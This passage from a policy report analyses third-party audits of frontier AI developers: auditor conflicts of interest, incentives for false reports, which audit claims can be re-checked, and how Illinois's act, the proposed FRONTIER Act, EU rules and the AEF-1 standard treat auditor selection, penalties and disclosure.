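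A model can also change after its audit. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose a system that uses secure hardware to let users verify that they are using the model that passed.

If developers had to keep every audited version and regulators received the raw results, the chance of exposure could rise a lot. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the regulator could always get the right version, found the fault 95% of the time and could prove 90% of the time that the auditor knew about it. If the regulator still checked 20% of reports, the chance of exposure would be about 17%, which is enough to keep auditor B honest, though auditor A would still need a reward.

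### Which claims a regulator can check now

How likely a false report is to come out depends heavily on what it claims:

| Claim in the audit report | Can a second team check it now? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This version gets a particular score on a fixed test | Yes | The same version, questions and settings |
| This attack makes the model misbehave | Yes | The attack and enough repeat runs |
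| The model refuses 99% of ordinary harmful requests | Yes, approximately | A fresh random sample of requests |
| The model can't carry out a dangerous task | Partly | Permission to retrain it, and skilled testers |
| The model misbehaves less than once in a million uses | Rarely | Millions of realistic test runs |
| The developer responded properly to warning signs in training | Only if the records survive | Access to old versions, logs and staff |
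| The company's safeguards are adequate | No | An agreed standard |

A second team can disprove the claim that a model can't do a dangerous task by getting the model to do it. An unsuccessful attempt is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million independent runs without a failure, and the runs would have to resemble real use.

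METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows why the last kind of claim is difficult to check. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second auditor with full access could reach a different conclusion without either report being false. Outsiders couldn't attempt the check because of the redactions.

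A regulator can make such judgements easier to check by asking auditors to state the facts behind them. For example, an auditor that calls a safeguard adequate could list the attacks it tried, how many succeeded, and how many successes would have led it to call the safeguard inadequate. A second team could check the attacks and the number that succeeded. Stating the threshold would make it harder for the auditor to lower its standard after seeing the result. Large penalties make sense for false statements about these facts. For the overall judgement, the regulator has to rely more on choosing an auditor with little reason to please the developer.

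## What laws and voluntary standards require of AI auditors

By December 2026, few legislators had tried to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The laws, bills and codes that call for outside audits of AI differ mainly in which ties between auditor and developer they forbid, who reads the full report, and what penalties auditors face for a false report.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

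Illinois was the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as very similar to California's and New York's transparency laws apart from the audits. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed one, requires annual audits from January 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

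Connecticut is trying licences instead. According to AI Frontiers, a law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. California's SB 813, which would have offered a full shield, failed in 2026, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

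The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, had a subtitle on independent verification. Its successor on auditing is the FRONTIER Act, which six representatives from both parties introduced on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred the bill to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

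The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new obligations on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The bill would probably override Illinois's audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit takes place. Connecticut's pilot might survive if certification there stays optional.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of commitments by some of the largest AI companies, calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with an independent board committee overseeing the findings (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business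 if accreditation became the norm. The objection is still a good one, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter includes terms for external evaluation. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits, which have been running since 2024, are the closest existing equivalent to audits of frontier AI developers, though they cover matters such as content moderation and advertising rather than frontier models.

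### What the auditor has to judge

An Illinois auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own published safety framework. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. But a second auditor can check compliance with written rules fairly reliably.

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of judgement. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, a requirement whose wording closely follows the Illinois act. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second judgement is closer to what the public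 wants to know but harder to re-check, especially because it covers benefits as well as risks.

The government could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the rules, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

None of these regimes makes a clear report a condition of releasing a model, so the stakes are lower than in the worked example. In Illinois, an unfavorable audit leads to bad publicity and possibly a civil penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. For lesser faults, the developer would have to describe its response, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The bill sets no fine for simply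 rejecting the IVO's advice. Similarly, under the DSA, a platform that gets anything other than a positive opinion has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

### Selection, payment and barred ties

In Illinois, the developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The fee rule prohibits a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but probably doesn't prevent it from hiring a different auditor after a critical one. Because the audits are annual, the auditor has to consider every year whether it will be rehired.

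Goodfire's position shows how narrow the first limit is. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, 19 months before OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor. The Illinois rule would bar Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor while holding those shares, but it would let OpenAI hire Goodfire even if Anthropic still owned part of it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a shareholder can influence a company without controlling it.

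The FRONTIER Act would be much stricter with IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, not just of its client, and report its sources of funding and revenue. Goodfire might fail this test. Transluce might too, because developers' staff have donated to it, and even METR would have to explain its free tokens. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set the exact rules. The bill doesn't expressly extend the ban on result-based fees to IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add one.

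A strict reading could leave few qualified IVOs, and the bill gives officials a reason to avoid such a reading. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so no developer would be assessed if no IVO qualified. The EU Code similarly lets a developer go ahead without an external evaluator if it can't find a qualified one despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

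Under the Code, an evaluator's qualifications are its expertise, its information security and its agreement to protect confidential information. None of these concerns money, so any protection against influence depends on how a developer interprets the word "independent". A developer also has to explain its choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office, but the explanation is about these qualifications.

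The DSA has the most specific rules on business ties. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. A similar limit on other services for AI would stop a firm from designing a developer's safety controls and then auditing them, one of the conflicts Desai describes. It would also remove the prospect of a consulting contract as a reward for a friendly audit. But ten years of repeat audits is worth much more than most consulting contracts, and Gujarat's auditors misreported even under a three-year limit.

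None of these texts has much about job offers from developers to auditors' staff. The Illinois act requires the audit report to list the staff involved, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing those conflicts. A job offer from the developer would presumably count as a conflict, but the act would not stop the person from accepting it the day after signing the report.

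### What a false report would cost the auditor

Illinois requires AI auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it does not license them. The lead auditor must sign the report, but the act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to the developer. An auditor that suppressed a flagged problem might be sued for fraud or negligence, but would owe no penalty under the act.

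The low maximum penalty partly makes up for this. Suppose hiding a violation saved a developer at most the maximum penalty of $3 million. With a 15% chance of exposure, auditor A would have no reason to collude if exposure cost it $3 million / 0.15 = $20 million, which is exactly what it can lose. But the act doesn't impose that cost, so A's honesty would depend on how much exposure damaged its reputation. A large developer might also pay far more than $3 million to avoid bad publicity.

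The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding, for example, that the IVO had lost its independence, that its methods were obsolete, or that models it had verified were not acceptably safe. The last ground does not require proof that the IVO knew about the fault, so it would discourage both carelessness and the suppression of known faults. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

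That exception would reward IVOs for reporting real faults. It would also give them a reason to list every weakness they could think of, in case one later caused an accident. Developers, who would hire the IVOs, would prefer those with shorter lists.

The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO hid a fault that led to $2 billion of property damage but injured nobody, the property's owners could not sue it even if they could prove it had lied.

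Some protection makes sense, because an honest auditor might otherwise refuse work where a single missed fault could bankrupt it. Protecting deliberate lies is harder to justify, although prosecutors could still charge an IVO that lied to the government under the general federal law against false statements.

The bill's fines on developers might do more to prevent collusion than its rules for IVOs. A developer would have to summarise the IVO's main findings for the Under Secretary, and if it left out something material, it could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. In the worked example, a fine of about $313 million on the developer was enough to stop it from bribing auditor A, provided that A would also lose its $20 million if exposed. Fines at the maximum daily rate would reach $313 million in a little over ten months, if a court accepted that the violation had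 lasted that long. In Illinois, the corresponding penalty for a first false statement is at most $1 million in total.

The DSA's fines for breaking its rules make a lenient audit more valuable to a platform. A platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or $6 billion for a company with sales of $100 billion, while Article 37 sets no penalty for auditors. But the European Commission can investigate a platform whatever its auditor concluded, so a lenient report offers only limited protection.

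Connecticut's limit of five approvals could make each one valuable enough to deter false reports, provided the department can withdraw an approval and would do so. But the department might be reluctant to lose one of only five IVOs.

### Who re-checks the audit and who reads it

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the American texts that explicitly allows an official to order back-checks. At any time, the Under Secretary could order a licensed IVO to carry out a new assessment, or order the developer to obtain one, to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". If the order went to the developer, it might get to choose the second auditor as well as the first. The bill sets no minimum share of reports to re-check, so an Under Secretary who was short of money or friendly to the industry could order none.

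The Illinois act doesn't provide for a second audit. The state would have trouble judging whether one was needed, because the auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. That would put them in the same position as the House of Commons committee that couldn't see the evidence behind METR's report on Anthropic. The developer must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the full text for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

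Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. This would largely prevent a developer from deleting findings from an honest auditor's report before the regulator sees them. The developer could redact only the public version, and the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days if officials thought the developer had cut too much. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access, and report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion.

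The rules for the bill's simpler compliance audits are less clear. One clause gives officials access to the redacted report, as in Illinois, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Congress should delete the first clause.

European regulators also see more than the public does. Under the DSA, a platform sends the complete audit report to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes a version without confidential information within three months of receiving the report. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, but normally publish at most a summary.

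The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it. Draft rules from 2026 would let it examine a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and would give it every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the draft and argued that outsiders can't detect some systemic risks through a model's ordinary interface. If the final rules keep these powers, the Commission will be able to re-check an audit more thoroughly than any of the American regulators could. But it would have to decide to use them, and the powers would do little to deter an auditor that expected it to check one model every few years.

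Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act does much to protect whistleblowers on an audit team. The Illinois act bars the developer from retaliating against staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, but it appears to cover the developer's employees, not the auditor's. The June draft of the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act contains none.

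### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Legislators have mostly left independence undefined, but auditors have begun to define it themselves. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in it, and it completes a checklist for each evaluation.

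After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on the Forum's ties to the industry, people involved in the Forum defended it by referring him to AEF-1. He responded in a December essay, complaining that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields and that about a third of its 39 references are to its contributors' own work.

He finds that the employment check leaves out past jobs and pending offers, because it covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors. Scientific journals usually have a look-back period. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

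Bak-Coleman describes three cases in which an evaluator had ties to the developer. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the published safety documentation for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. A former OpenAI employee worked on evaluations and infrastructure for METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist for that report didn't mention the earlier job. When METR assessed Anthropic before its stock-market flotation, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.

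The third case is less damning than it looks, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. METR told its readers about the talks even though the employment question didn't require it. The standard also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which would surely include a job offer. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch it. That is still a weakness, because an evaluator less scrupulous than METR could answer every question truthfully and leave the offer out. Adding a look-back period and a question about job talks would fix this with little extra work.

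Disclosure doesn't remove the temptation. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they also bar panel members with a relevant tie from voting on the recommendations it affects, though those members may join the discussion. The associations count ties to competitors of the company whose product is under discussion, which AEF-1 covers only through disclosure. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone who is discussing a job with a developer run tests, but keep them out of decisions about the conclusions.

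Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about ties to friends, colleagues and relatives such as a sister. The standard does address shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant.

The Forum would find it much harder to address evaluators' hope of future access. Nearly every evaluator wants to test the developer's next model, so the same disclosure would appear in nearly every report and be of little use to readers. A law can do more by requiring access. The FRONTIER Act would make developers give their IVO timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. An IVO could then write a critical report without losing access during the job, though the developer could still replace it afterwards.

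Donors' stakes in AI companies are easier to address, because evaluators could name their large donors and state which have significant holdings in the developer or its rivals. These stakes wouldn't be covered by the Illinois ban on financial interests, which applies only to the developer and the auditor. The FRONTIER Act's funding reports would identify the donors, but not necessarily their holdings.

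### Competence and incentives

The four regimes with the most detailed terms compare as follows:

| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | EU Code of Practice | DSA, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Voluntary; in use | Law; in use |
| Who selects | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Platform |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer, by implication | Left open | Platform |
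| Ties barred | Financial interests; result-based fees | Dependence on the AI industry; details left to regulation | Evaluator must be independent | Related services within 12 months; over 10 years as auditor; result-based fees |
| Who licenses | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can re-check | No provision | An IVO, on government order | Commission, under the AI Act | Commission |
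| Auditor's penalty for a false report | None in the act | Loss of licence; very limited liability | None in the Code | None in Article 37 |
| What the regulator sees | Redacted report | Full report | Available reports | Full report |
| What the public sees | Redacted report | Redacted report | Summary at most | Report without confidential parts |

The EU Code comes closest to choosing auditors by competence alone, since its detailed tests cover only whether the evaluator can do the work and keep secrets. By Desai's account, the White House accord tests for neither competence nor independence. The Illinois act, the DSA and AEF-1 also address incentives, but only by barring certain ties or requiring their disclosure. These rules impose no further penalty on an auditor that gets around them and lies.

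Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act go further by giving auditors an official status that they would want to keep, and the FRONTIER Act adds back-checks. No regime in this section assigns auditors, pays them for accuracy, or commits the regulator to re-checking a fixed share of reports. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Under Secretary could commit to re-checking without further legislation, by announcing that a second IVO would repeat a fifth of all assessments, chosen by lottery. Assigning the first IVO would probably require changing the bill, because the bill leaves the hiring to the developer.
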